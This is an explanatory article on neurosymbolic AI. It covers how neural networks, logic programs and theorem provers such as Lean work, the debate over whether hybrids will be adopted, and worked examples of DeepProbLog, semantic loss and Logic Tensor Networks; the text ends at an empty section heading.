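# Combining neural networks with theorem provers and logic programs: the prospects, the obstacles and the dispute over adoption

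## Background on neural networks, logic programs and theorem provers

Neurosymbolic AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research that combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with programs that manipulate explicit symbols by fixed rules. The symbolic part might be a logic program, a constraint solver or software that checks mathematical proofs. The combined system is called a neurosymbolic system, or hybrid. Researchers have built hybrids since at least the early 1990s, drawing on two traditions that were rivals for decades. Symbolic methods dominated AI from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. Neural networks became dominant after 2012, once researchers had worked out how to train large ones on graphics processors. The large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are neural networks.

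Researchers disagree about the future of hybrid systems. Some think that neural networks will never reason reliably without a symbolic component. Others want to build logic into the network's training, or to have the network write proofs that a separate program checks. Still others expect general neural models to improve until hybrids are unnecessary. Judging between these views requires a rough understanding of how neural networks, logic programs and theorem provers work.

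### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, its weights. Numbers go in (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say) and numbers come out (a score for "cat"). To train it, engineers run it on examples, compute a single figure for how wrong the outputs are, and work out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that figure. Then they move every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

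$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $w$ a weight and $\eta$ a small step size. Gradient descent is this step, repeated a great many times.

The method only works if a small change in a weight produces a small, measurable change in the error. Perceptrons, an early type of artificial neuron, don't meet this condition because they output only 0 or 1. Fermat's Library's *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* contrasts them with the sigmoid neuron, whose output $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is continuous and differentiable. For example, if a sigmoid neuron has one input fixed at 1, a weight of −0.5 and a correct answer of 1, raising the weight to −0.4 lifts the output from 0.378 to 0.401 and cuts the squared error from 0.387 to 0.358. The drop in error shows that the weight is moving in the right direction. A perceptron that switches on above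 zero outputs 0 at both weights, so its error stays at 1 and the zero slope doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

A logical rule, like a perceptron, outputs one of two values, in this case true or false. Because the output jumps between them instead of changing gradually, a network whose error is computed from the rule's output can't be trained by gradient descent without some workaround.

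### Logic programs and backward search

A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules, from which an engine derives answers. Here is a complete one in Prolog, the first practical language of this kind:

```
parent(bob, cleo).
parent(ann, bob).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts: Bob is a parent of Cleo, and Ann is a parent of Bob. The third is a rule, in which `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. The capital letters are variables, which can stand for anyone.

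Barua (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, traces the idea behind Prolog to reading such rules as instructions for proving the conclusion by proving each of the conditions. The engine therefore starts from the question and works backward. For example, the question "Who is a grandparent of Cleo?" is written in Prolog as `grandparent(Who, cleo)`.

1. The query matches the conclusion of the rule if Z is Cleo. The engine now has two things to prove: `parent(Who, Y)` and `parent(Y, cleo)`.
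2. It tries the first fact, which makes Who Bob and Y Cleo. The second condition becomes `parent(cleo, cleo)`. No fact matches that, so this path is dead.
3. The engine backs up and tries the second fact, which makes Who Ann and Y Bob. The second condition becomes `parent(bob, cleo)`, and that is the first fact in the program.
4. Every condition now rests on a fact, and the engine returns Ann.

The programmer did not have to specify how to search. The same three lines also answer the reverse question, who Ann's grandchildren are, and the chain of matches explains the answer. However, the engine cannot detect wrong facts. If a clerk typed "bob" instead of "rob", the output would give no sign of the error.

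### Solvers, automated provers and proof assistants

A solver takes a set of constraints and looks for values that satisfy all of them, or shows that no such values exist. For example, three yes-or-no variables might have to satisfy three constraints: *a* or *b*; not-*a* or *b*; not-*b* or *c*. The first two force *b* to be true whatever *a* is, and the third then forces *c* to be true. A solver returns an assignment with *b* and *c* both true. If the constraint not-*c* is added, it reports that there is no solution. Problems of this type are called SAT (for satisfiability) problems. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that SAT solvers can reason over millions of variables, which no human could do.

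An automated theorem prover searches for a proof that a statement follows from given premises. Barua describes the classic method, resolution, which assumes the statement is false and looks for a contradiction. Suppose the premises are that Socrates is human and that all humans are mortal, and the goal is to prove that Socrates is mortal. The prover assumes that he is not mortal. Combined with the second premise, this gives "Socrates is not human", which contradicts the first premise and completes the proof. Programs such as Vampire and E apply this idea with many techniques for choosing which statements to combine next. The choice matters because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. If the goal doesn't follow from the premises, the search may never end.

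A proof assistant puts most of the burden of finding the proof on its user. The user, a person or an AI model, writes the proof in a formal language and the software checks every step. Lean is the one that matters most for what follows. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives a minimal example:

```
theorem symmetry_example (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
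  exact h.symm
```

The first line is the statement. It takes two natural numbers, `a` and `b`, and an assumption, named `h`, that `a = b`. The claim, `b = a`, comes after the last single colon. The second line is the whole proof. It swaps the two sides of `h`, which gives exactly the claim.

Commands like `exact` are called tactics, and a longer proof uses a sequence of them, each changing what remains to be proved. Lean converts the finished script into a single formal object called a proof term. In Lean's underlying theory, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A small part of Lean, the kernel, therefore checks a proof by checking that the proof term has the right type. If the second line had been `exact h`, Lean would have rejected it, because `h` is a proof of `a = b` and the claim is `b = a`. The kernel doesn't search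 for proofs, and it checks them the same way whether a person or a program wrote them. It is meant to be sound, which means that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

Most people who prove theorems in Lean build on Mathlib, a shared library that, according to Tan, holds hundreds of thousands of formalized theorems. Much of the skill, for a person or a language model, is finding existing lemmas that help with the proof.

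The boundaries between these tools are not strict. The proof assistant Isabelle has a component, Sledgehammer, that adds powerful automation to its proofs. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, relies on solvers even more heavily. In Tan's example, a loop adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*. The programmer states that the result should equal *n*(*n*+1)/2 and adds two hints: the counter *i* always stays between 0 and *n*, and after *i* rounds the running total equals *i*(*i*+1)/2. Dafny translates the code, the claim and the hints into logical conditions and proves them by automated reasoning. Tan notes that more automation makes proofs quicker to write but limits what they can express.

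### Why each side wants the other

Hand-written rules are exact, but they take work to write and cope badly with input that nobody foresaw. In 1999, McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre illustrated this in *Hybrid Neural Systems* with an alarm that goes on if the temperature is above 60 and rising, or if it is above 70. Cases such as 55 and rising or 65 and falling each need a further rule. Sensor noise adds to the problem, since a reading of 59.9 instead of 60.1 can change the outcome. This is a nuisance with one variable and close to hopeless with fifty. McGarry and colleagues thought it most unlikely that any rule base outside small, restricted applications would be complete enough to deal with deviant input.

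Expert systems, which companies adopted enthusiastically in the 1970s and 1980s, combined a store of rules taken from human specialists with an engine that chained the rules together. MYCIN used about 450 rules to diagnose blood infections as well as some experts and considerably better than junior doctors. XCON, at the Digital Equipment Corporation, cut the time needed to configure a VAX computer from as much as 90 days to about 90 minutes. But people had to get every rule from a specialist, write it in formal language and keep the growing collection consistent as the facts changed. This knowledge-engineering bottleneck, together with the systems' brittleness outside their intended domains, helped end the boom in the late 1980s.

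Translating mathematics into formal language is still a bottleneck. Tan reports that before mathematicians could formalize a recent theorem of Peter Scholze's in Lean, a team of experts spent a month translating just the statement of the key intermediate result. Tan also thinks language models are now making the most progress in writing formal statements and finding proofs, which is a large part of why the old idea of combining neural networks with theorem provers looks more practical than it did.

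A network avoids the bottleneck by learning from data. It tolerates noise and missing values, and it gives some sensible output at 65 degrees and falling even if no training example had exactly that reading. But what it has learned is spread across all its weights. McGarry and colleagues imagined a network trained to recognize every European aircraft, which would have no separate part for recognizing French ones that someone could cut out. For the same reason, nobody can find the rule "always sound the alarm above 70" in the network and confirm that it holds. Training can strongly encourage the network to follow such a rule, but Marra and colleagues stress that rewards and penalties permit trade-offs and guarantee nothing about future inputs. A separate symbolic layer can check each output against a formal specification (a precise statement of what the system must do) and block the ones that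 fail. The resulting guarantee is only as good as the specification and the link between its symbols and the world, so a rule about temperatures above 70 doesn't help if the thermometer is broken.

### Tight and loose coupling

Neural networks can be combined with logic programs and theorem provers in many ways, and there are many schemes for classifying the combinations. Schmid, in *Hybridization Beyond Modularity* (2026), lists several, from Larry Medsker's 1994 division into loosely coupled, tightly coupled and fully integrated systems to the six types Henry Kautz proposed in 2020. In Medsker's scheme, loosely coupled modules exchanged files, while tightly coupled ones shared memory. That difference hardly matters now, but the terms are still useful for describing a difference in how the network learns.

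In tight coupling, the network is trained through the logic. For example, DeepProbLog, a system that attaches networks to a probabilistic logic program, can train a network to read handwritten digits from pairs labelled only with their sum. The network gives probabilities for each digit, the program's addition rule converts them into a probability for each possible sum, and training uses the error in the sum to correct the network's digit predictions. Probabilities also provide the slope that training needs and true-or-false logic lacks. If the network gives 0.9 to "the first digit is 1" and 0.8 to "the second digit is 2", and the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.72, which changes smoothly as either probability changes.

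In loose coupling the network produces text, code or a proof, and a separate symbolic program runs or checks it. A language model that writes a Lean proof and reads the error messages is loosely coupled to Lean. Some cases sit near the line. Developers often train such models by rewarding them when Lean accepts a proof, so the checker does affect learning. But what comes back is a verdict on the finished proof. The checker does not work out which of the network's internal symbols was to blame, as the addition rule does for the digits, so these systems belong with the loose ones. (Usage varies: Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, describe AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, as a tight integration.)

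Loosely coupled designs have always been easier to build, and McGarry and colleagues found in 1999 that the vast majority of hybrids consisted of separate modules for this reason. By 2026, Schmid had left modular designs out of the classification, arguing that every complex AI system now has them.

### Two meanings of mainstream adoption

People who disagree about whether hybrids will become mainstream are often arguing about different claims. One is that hybrids will displace general neural models, so that a hospital or bank that would use a large language model today would instead choose a system with explicit logic at its core. The other is that general neural models will remain the main component but routinely use symbolic tools, running code, calling a solver or submitting a proof to Lean when a task requires it.

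The second claim is much easier to satisfy. Marra and colleagues consider symbolic methods already central to the development of frontier models, both as tools that the models call and as a source of training signal. They are much more cautious about anything like the first claim. Academic groups that try to beat industry to the next "killer app" face a difficult task in most cases, because private companies have so much more data and computing power. Not every advocate of symbolic methods hopes for displacement, either. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that symbolic methods will move out of the internal machinery of AI systems and toward the interface with people, who need explicit symbols to supervise what the learned models do.

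Researchers also disagree about what counts as neurosymbolic. Chiatti and colleagues call the approach "not a niche" and count language models that use tools among its successes, whereas Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (2026), exclude tool use unless explicit symbolic operations constrain or check what the network does. Under this stricter definition, a model whose proofs are checked by Lean qualifies, but a chatbot that looks something up in a search engine does not. Neither example is evidence that hybrids are displacing general neural models, since both rely mainly on a general neural model.

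## The case that neural networks need symbolic reasoning

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known advocate of hybrid systems, has argued since the 1990s that networks trained on examples cannot reason reliably on their own. His argument starts from how people generalize. He pointed out in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) that someone who hears "if glork then frum" and then "glork" can conclude "frum" without knowing what either word means. Computer programs get the same generality from variables. The rule *y* = *x* + 2 works for every value of *x*, including numbers nobody has tried.

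### Marcus's argument from variables

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives the fullest version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Reliable reasoning requires operations over variables. These work the same way for every member of a class, whether or not the system has met that member before.
2. A network trained on examples does well on inputs that resemble the examples, but often fails on inputs that don't.
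3. The only machinery known to carry out operations over variables reliably is symbol manipulation, which all ordinary software uses.
4. Symbol manipulation doesn't explain how a system could learn, and networks are good at learning.
5. So robust AI needs some combination of the two.

Much of the support for the first premise comes from studies of people. In a 1999 experiment, Marcus and three colleagues found that seven-month-old infants could pick up the pattern in "la ta ta" (one syllable, then another twice) and recognize it in entirely different syllables.

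For the second premise, Marcus uses a small network that learns to copy binary numbers. Its training examples are all even numbers, such as 0010 and 1010, so they end in 0. The network then correctly copies even numbers it hasn't seen, such as 1110. But given 1111 it outputs 1110, and given 0011 it outputs 0010.

Gradient descent explains the mistake. For a weight that leads from input $i$ to unit $j$, the slope of the error is

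$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \delta_j x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the value of the input and $\delta_j$ is the error signal reaching the unit. The last input is 0 in every training example, so the slope for its weights is always zero and training never changes them. Meanwhile, the last output unit only ever learns to produce 0. It has its own weights, so it gains nothing from what the other three output units have learned about copying.

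Marcus argued in 1998 that this limitation holds for feedforward networks, in which signals travel in one direction, and for simple recurrent networks, an early design for handling sequences. Extra hidden layers didn't help. But the result depends on the architecture. A network that applied the same weights to each digit in turn would copy the fourth digit as soon as it could copy the other three. The transformers behind today's language models also share weights across positions, so the 1998 argument doesn't rule out that they can generalize correctly, though they aren't guaranteed to because they also use information about position.

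Marcus has always allowed that a network could implement symbol manipulation internally, even without its builders realizing it. Marcus would count such a network's success as a victory for symbols as well as for networks. This makes the claim that networks need symbols much easier to defend but also weaker, because a language model that had learned to use variables would satisfy it without a logic program or theorem prover. The case for hybrids needs the stronger claim that networks won't learn such operations well enough from data alone.

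### Extracting rules and reusing them

Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb, two computer scientists who describe neurosymbolic AI as the third wave of AI, want to extract rules from networks as well as put rules in. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, describes a repeating cycle in which developers train a network for a while and then extract a symbolic description of what it has learned. They reason formally about that description, and experts can question or correct it. The developers then build the resulting knowledge into a more compact network and continue training on new data.

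One of d'Avila Garcez's examples is a network that learns from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller. Suppose developers can extract the rule that when X is greater than Y, it is also greater than anything smaller than Y. The rule applies to any number of towers of any height. It also applies to handwritten digits, even though nothing in an image of a 7 shows that it is greater than a 3. A system without the rule might need examples of all 45 pairs of digits. The rule would reduce the data needed to the nine comparisons between neighbours (1 is greater than 0, 2 is greater than 1, and so on), from which the system could work out the rest.

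A second claimed benefit is that errors stop accumulating. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the earlier ones. If each step of an argument has a 97% chance of being right and one mistake ruins the result, a 23-step argument will fail more often than it succeeds. A logic engine can apply a chain of rules of any length without adding mistakes of its own. This solves the problem only if the rules are true without exception, as the rule about "greater than" is. If each rule holds in 97% of cases, the conclusion can go wrong just as easily, even though the engine applies the rules exactly.

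Extracting rules from a network is the harder problem. d'Avila Garcez calls it the main bottleneck and describes doing it for a large language model as daunting, "if not impossible". The proposed alternative is to extract knowledge from small parts of a network during training and measure how closely the rules match the network's behavior. This measure, called fidelity, doesn't show whether the network was right about the world. Marra and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, present smaller models, less training data and better generalization as a research hypothesis. The programme is therefore a plausible way to make AI cheaper, but there is so far little evidence that it works at the scale of a frontier model.

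### Kautz's six types

Someone could accept all of this and still not know what kind of hybrid to build. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist, distinguished six types in 2020:

- A network takes in symbols and produces symbols, as a language model does with words.
- A symbolic program calls on a network for help. In AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, a search through possible moves uses networks to judge positions.
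- A network turns raw data into symbols, and a separate program reasons about them. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner answers questions about pictures in this way.
- A symbolic program generates or labels the examples from which a network learns. For instance, algebra software can produce solved problems in calculus.
- Developers convert rules into the structure of a network or into its training objective.
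- A network calls on a symbolic reasoning engine as part of its own operation.

The first type is so broad that it includes every chatbot. d'Avila Garcez excludes it because having symbols as input and output doesn't make a language model neurosymbolic, but he accepts a model that writes code and has a computer execute it. By that standard, today's coding agents are hybrids. Marcus also counts Google Search, which combines networks with a large database of explicit facts, and AlphaGo, whose networks he notes play worse without tree search. The success of these hybrids doesn't show that every reliable system must be one, a claim Marcus called a conjecture in 2020.

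### Puzzles larger than the training examples

The second premise implies that networks will do badly on new combinations of familiar parts. Researchers call the ability to handle such combinations compositional generalization. A common test is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The same short procedure works for any number of discs, so someone who understands it for three can also solve the puzzle with ten. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that language models solved small versions of the puzzle but failed on larger ones.

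Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a 2026 follow-up in which Timothy Duggan and three colleagues at Tufts University used a version of the puzzle with blocks. They compared a hybrid, which used a network to recognize patterns and a symbolic planner to choose moves, with two vision-language-action models, which are networks popular in robotics that turn images and instructions into movements.

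| | Hybrid | Vision-language-action models |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocks | 95% success | 34% for the better one |
| Four blocks (not seen before) | 78% success | Neither completed the task |

The hybrid also used nearly 100 times less energy. Marcus takes the results as a sign that neurosymbolic AI is the stronger starting point, with the potential to generalize better and run more efficiently. He would rather put the next trillion dollars into hybrids than into language models.

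The experiment is good evidence that a planner helps when the task has a few fixed rules, but weaker evidence for the second premise. The better network succeeded only 34% of the time with three blocks, so poor generalization can't be the whole reason it failed with four. The hybrid had a large advantage because its designers had built it for this purpose, as Marcus acknowledges. Even so, the hybrid's success rate fell by 17 points when the researchers added a block. An exact planner handles four blocks as reliably as three, so the extra failures probably came from the parts that handle vision and movement.

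Marra and colleagues cite two similar results. Neural Logic Machines, a design that learned sorting and graph problems from small examples, then solved larger ones. A method for training neural and symbolic parts together beat purely neural systems when tested on longer sums than those in training, and on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more discs. In all these tasks, the correct rules stay the same as the problem grows. Marra and colleagues caution that the benefit may depend on whether the encoded knowledge is still valid in the new setting, and outside puzzles and arithmetic it often won't be.

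### How consistent the best models are

In 2020, Marcus illustrated the unreliability of language models with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Given a passage about six frogs on a log, in which two leave and three join, it put the new total at seventeen. Such mistakes are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a better test of those models, a benchmark of 544 questions that need no expertise. One asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign.

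According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the questions come in 136 families, each with one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. This makes the benchmark a fairly direct test of the first two premises, since a system that had learned the right general operation should get all four right every time. The researchers kept only original questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores are not estimates of how often models fail at everyday questions in general.

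On a single try, the five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also scored the models more strictly, giving credit for a family of four questions only if the model answered all four correctly on each of four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. By this measure, these five models averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. The lowest score among all 18 models was 18.6%.

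These results support Marcus's claim that the models are unreliable, since a calculator that got one elementary sum in 30 wrong would be unacceptable. But the pattern of errors doesn't look like a general inability to apply rules. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get a perfect score on only about 61% of the families. The actual average was 86%, so the mistakes cluster in a small number of families. When one success in four tries was enough, the top five models solved every family, which means that they had the ability but didn't use it consistently.

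People are not perfectly consistent either. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top five models. This matters because Marcus's standard for robust AI is what we would expect of an ordinary adult. Kelly and colleagues also contrast the models' elementary mistakes with AI's contributions to research, such as formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. A model that stayed close to its training examples seems unlikely to help find new mathematics, so this counts against the second premise, although a symbolic program was needed to verify the result.

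Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, partly because 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, breaks these errors down further. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects accounted for 23%. A logic engine would not repair most of these mistakes, because it can't detect wrong facts. Counting is a partial exception, since a program could keep the tally if the network identified each object correctly, but it couldn't count an object that the network had missed.

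Marcus also expects language models to be unreliable because they have no built-in way to check their own work, and sees this as perhaps their deepest problem. The exam gives this view some support for images, where letting the models reason for longer helped much less than it did on text and symbolic tasks. The larger gains on text suggest that models can avoid or correct at least some mistakes by themselves.

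Symbolic tools can help most with the remaining 27% of errors. The text questions involve arithmetic, following strict constraints and manipulating symbols by rule regardless of their meaning, all of which ordinary software does exactly. Faisal reports that the models had no access to code during the exam. A few lines of Python would probably have prevented many of these mistakes. That is a good reason to give general models symbolic tools, but a much weaker reason to replace them.

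## The case for building logic into the training of a network

Supporters of tight coupling want the rule for addition built into training, so that errors in the total can be used to correct how the network reads each digit. Running a few lines of Python can fix a model's arithmetic, but it doesn't improve the model's reading of digits. With the rule built in, the network doesn't have to learn addition from examples, since a programmer can write the rule in one line. The network can also learn from indirect labels, which are cheaper to collect. For example, a shop may have the total of every handwritten receipt on file but no label for each digit.

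The other attraction is a readable trace from symbols to answer. Marra and colleagues point out that users can follow the trace back to a misread symbol, correct it and train the network further on the correction. But the trace doesn't explain how the network got the symbols from the image.

### How the label for a sum trains a digit reader

DeepProbLog shows most clearly how this works. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, started from ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts can have probabilities, and added the neural predicate, a fact whose probability is the output of a network. A program for adding two handwritten digits needs only two lines:

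```
nn(reader, [Image], D, [0,...,9]) :: shows(Image, D).
total(Image1, Image2, Sum) :- shows(Image1, D1), shows(Image2, D2), Sum is D1 + D2.
```

The first line attaches a network, `reader`, which gives a probability for each of the ten digits an image might show. The second line is the rule for addition.

Suppose a training example has an image of a 1, an image of a 2 and a single label, their sum, 3. Partway through training, the network gives the first image a 0.6 chance of being 1 and a 0.4 chance of being 7. It gives the second image a 0.5 chance of being 2 and a 0.5 chance of being 3. Let $a_i$ be the network's probability that the first image shows the digit $i$, and $b_j$ its probability that the second shows $j$.

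Working backward from the label, the engine finds four ways to make 3, which are 0+3, 1+2, 2+1 and 3+0. Only one of them can be true at a time, so their probabilities add up:

$$P = a_0b_3 + a_1b_2 + a_2b_1 + a_3b_0 = 0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 0.30$$

Adding up the probabilities of all the assignments that make a formula true is called weighted model counting. DeepProbLog compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which it can reuse for every pair of images with the same label. The loss is the negative logarithm of the result, so it would be zero if the network were certain of the correct sum:

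$$L = -\ln P = -\ln 0.30 \approx 1.20$$

The next step is to find out how the loss responds to each digit probability. In the formula for $P$, each $a_i$ is multiplied by $b_{3-i}$, the probability of the digit that would complete the sum. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = -\frac{b_{3-i}}{P}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j} = -\frac{a_{3-j}}{P}$$

| Digit probability | Current value | Slope of $P$ | Slope of $L$ |
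|---|---|---|---|
| Image one is 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.67 |
| Image one is 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.67 |
| Image one is 7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Image two is 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −2.00 |
| Image two is 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All the other slopes are zero. A negative slope for $L$ means that raising the probability would reduce the loss. The slope for 0 is unhelpful, because image one shows a 1 and the network has already ruled out 0. But the slope for each digit in image one depends only on the network's probabilities for image two, where 2 and 3 are equally likely. The slope for 0, which comes from the wrong explanation 0+3, is therefore as steep as the slope for 1, which comes from 1+2.

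The network's output layer changes the effect of that pull. Training doesn't move the probabilities directly. The network first computes a score $s_k$ for each digit, and a softmax layer turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$a_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Working the slopes back through this layer gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = a_k - \frac{a_k b_{3-k}}{P}$$

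The fraction is the digit's share of the total probability of the correct sum. The slope is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for the digit 1, 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 for 7, and zero for 0. Training therefore raises the score for 1, lowers the score for 7 and leaves the score for 0 unchanged. A real softmax layer never outputs exactly zero, but if 0 had a probability of 0.001, its slope would still be 600 times smaller in magnitude than the slope for 1.

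For image two, the slopes are −0.5 for the digit 2 and 0.5 for the digit 3. If training could adjust the scores directly, one step of size 1 would raise the probability of 1 in image one to 0.77 and the probability of 2 in image two to 0.73. The probability of the correct sum would rise from 0.30 to 0.56, although nobody had labelled either digit.

This works only because the network already gave 1 the higher probability. If it had given the 0.6 to 0 instead, the same arithmetic would have pushed it further toward 0. In some tasks, a network can settle permanently on the wrong symbols while still getting the answers right.

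The slope formula also shows that the network needs the logic only to supply each digit's share of the probability of the correct sum. Marra and colleagues list it as a misconception that the symbolic component must itself be differentiable. A method called EM-NeSy can use any reasoning engine that calculates these shares, and it trains the network on them as if they were labels. When the engine calculates them exactly, the gradient is the same as above. So the jump between true and false doesn't prevent training, as long as something can calculate how likely each symbol is given the answer.

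### What the addition rule was worth

The main experiments on this task are now history. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, compared the hybrid with a conventional image network that learned to sort pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. Both trained on the same pairs. Their accuracy on new pairs was:

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Conventional network |
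|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |

The conventional network has to learn what to do with 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to recognize ten digits. DeepProbLog's advantage is therefore largest when data are scarce, but it is also least dependable then. With 300 pairs, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across runs.

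Manhaeve and colleagues then reused the trained network, without further training, in a slightly different program that adds two-digit numbers. It got 93.4% of the sums right, close to what we would expect if its only mistakes were in reading digits. An accuracy of 97.2% on two images implies about 98.6% per image, so it would read four images correctly about 94.5% of the time. A conventional network got only 60.9% of the sums right after training on 15,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, and 1.3% after training on 1,500 pairs.

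A program can also describe how the labels were produced. In one test, the researchers replaced 80% of the labels with random numbers. The conventional network's accuracy fell to 8.8% and DeepProbLog's to 46.4%. When the researchers added to the program the possibility that a label was random, DeepProbLog's accuracy rose to 73.2%, and it estimated that 80.3% of the labels were random.

In another experiment, the program contained a sorting procedure with one gap, the decision whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. A network learned to make this decision from lists of two to six numbers, and the completed program then sorted lists of 64 without a mistake. Differentiable Forth, an earlier system with the same kind of gap, was trained on lists of four and sorted only 21% of the long lists correctly.

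These results support the claim that rules reduce what a network must learn, but the comparison favors the hybrid. The conventional network was not given the rule for addition, and in the sorting task the programmers had supplied nearly the whole algorithm. The results show that a correct and complete rule can replace a lot of data. They provide little evidence about tasks for which nobody can write such a rule, or for which direct labels are easy to obtain.

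### Adding rules as a penalty

Often developers don't have a program that produces the answer, only a rule that any valid answer must satisfy. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turned such rules into an extra term in the training objective. If $\alpha$ is the rule and $p_i$ is the network's probability that the $i$-th output is true, the semantic loss is, up to a constant factor,

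$$L^s(\alpha, p) = -\log \sum_{x \models \alpha} \; \prod_{i:\, x_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\, x_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

The sum runs over every assignment $x$ of true and false that satisfies the rule. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the outputs would satisfy the rule if each were set by tossing a biased coin, with the network's probabilities as the biases.

Take the rule that a picture belongs to exactly one of three classes, and suppose the outputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance that only the first is true is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504. The corresponding figures for the second and third are 0.054 and 0.024. The total is 0.582, which gives a loss of 0.54. With more decisive outputs of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the total rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20. The calculation never uses the correct class, so unlabelled pictures can contribute to training. Developers add the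 result to the ordinary loss with a weight $w$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{existing}} + w \, L^s$$

In the original experiments, Xu and colleagues gave a network 100 labelled handwritten digits and left the other training images unlabelled. Semantic loss raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. On pictures of clothing, it raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7%, while ladder networks, a leading technique at the time, reached 81.5%. But when every clothing picture had a label, the gain disappeared (89.8% with semantic loss and 89.9% without).

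Most of the gain on digits probably didn't depend on logic. A simpler penalty that only discouraged uncertain outputs reached 96.3% with 100 labels, about two points below semantic loss. The stronger argument for semantic loss is that it also covers rules such as "the chosen edges must form a path between these two points". Xu and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to extend the uncertainty penalty to such rules.

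Semantic loss applies the rule only during training. Marra and colleagues note that a method with an explicit symbolic component lets users inspect the reasoning behind each prediction, whereas semantic loss leaves the rule implicit in the network's weights. Because nothing enforces the rule after training, the network can still propose a path with a gap in it.

Logic Tensor Networks also put rules into the training objective, but they use degrees of truth instead of probabilities. In the main paper, *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), each object is a list of numbers, such as the features of an image. Each predicate is a function, usually a network, that takes these numbers and returns a truth value from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the networks to make the whole set of rules as true as possible.

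This requires numerical versions of words like "and" and "every". *LTNtorch* (2024), a software implementation, offers several versions of "and". If A has a truth value of 0.9 and B of 0.8, then "A and B" is 0.72 if the developer chooses to multiply the values, 0.8 if the developer takes the smaller, and 0.7 under the Łukasiewicz version, which adds them and subtracts 1. For "every", *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which uses loan applications as an example, gives

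$$\forall x: \quad 1 - \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - u_i)^p \right)^{1/p}$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are the truth values for the individual objects and $p$ sets how strict the rule is. Suppose "this cat has a tail" has truth values of 1, 0.9 and 0.2 for three cats. With $p = 1$, "every cat has a tail" is simply the average, 0.70. With $p = 2$ it drops to 0.53, and as $p$ grows it approaches the value for the worst case, 0.2. An earlier paper, *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (2017), presents this tolerance as an advantage. A tailless cat doesn't refute the rule, which then means that cats normally have tails.

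Graded truth values, however, do not follow the laws of logic. "A" and "A and A" mean the same thing, but if A has a truth value of 0.6 and "and" means multiplication, the longer version gets 0.36. The contradiction "A and not A" gets 0.24, when it should get zero. Xu and colleagues found that fuzzy encodings were highly sensitive to how the developer wrote the rule, while equivalent formulas always have the same semantic loss. Graded truth is a sensible choice for rules of thumb with many exceptions, but a poor one if the developer added logic for its exact meaning.

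### Learning which symbols match and which rules hold

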